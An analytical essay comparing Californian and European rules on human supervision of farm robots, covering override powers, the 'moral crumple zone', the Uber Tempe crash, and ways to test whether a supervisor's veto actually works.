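California would require a person at the controls of a vineyard robot with reliable sensors, even if the robot could stop itself faster than that person could stop it. But if the sensors failed without warning, the Californian operator could still stop the robot, while a remote supervisor in Europe might receive no alert.

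California's memo allows one substitute for the operator, keeping people out of the field. This serves the same purpose as a factory fence, but a field may have nothing to stop someone from walking in. The European rules require a protected boundary or a machine that detects people, so they do not depend on everyone knowing where the robot is.

The two European laws may conflict over overrides. Article 14 calls for a person to be able to override an AI system, but under the Machinery Regulation the machine must keep performing its safety functions while it follows a supervisor's orders. Suppose an AI detector identifies a person and stops the yard robot, but the supervisor believes the object is a tarpaulin. A general power to override would let the supervisor drive the robot on, possibly into someone the camera does not show. The Commission could avoid this by giving the supervisor an unconditional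 power to stop the robot but only a restricted power to move it.

### Does a required supervisor prevent harm or carry the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. If a law requires a supervisor but does not ensure that they can act in time, a company may gain someone to blame without making its robot any safer.

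Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have few of the tools they need, and that official frameworks rarely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements. Their evidence comes mainly from software, where the overseer reads text and code, but an alert about a moving machine can create the same problem. If a remote supervisor needs five seconds to open the right camera, a tractor moving at 5 mph travels 11 m in that time. The log would then show that the supervisor received a warning and failed to stop the tractor.

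The aftermath of the Tempe crash gives the objection some support. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, but an attentive supervisor would probably still have had time to stop the car, so the case does not show that her role existed only to take the blame.

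How far the objection applies depends on the machine's speed and the person's position. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as before, an attentive operator on a tractor moving at 2 mph could stop it in about 1.3 m, so the Californian rule can give the operator a real veto. That veto becomes less reliable over a ten-hour shift on a tractor that rarely makes a mistake. The rule requires yearly safety instruction but not checks that the operator is still paying attention.

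The Machinery Regulation is less open to the objection because it requires machines to be safe without constant supervision. It also makes the supervisor's view a design requirement, so if the supervisor could not see a blind corner, investigators would have reason to examine the manufacturer's choices as well as the supervisor's.

Article 14 likewise places duties on the provider, but a manufacturer could meet its provision on over-reliance by simply printing a warning in the manual. A warning would not make the watching any less monotonous, so it would probably protect the manufacturer in court more than it protected anyone near the robot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing the work itself, such as by rotating overseers before their attention fades and adding pauses that make them think.

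Regulators could also ask for evidence that the supervisor's veto works. Before deploying a robot, a company could stage dangerous situations with a dummy and record how often its supervisors stopped the robot in time. If they usually failed to do so for a particular hazard, the company would need an automatic limit for that hazard and could not count the supervisor as a safeguard against it. Near-miss reports, like those in one of California's four options, could provide similar evidence once the robots were in use. To be useful, the reports would have to include what the supervisor could see, how many seconds they had, and who was on duty.
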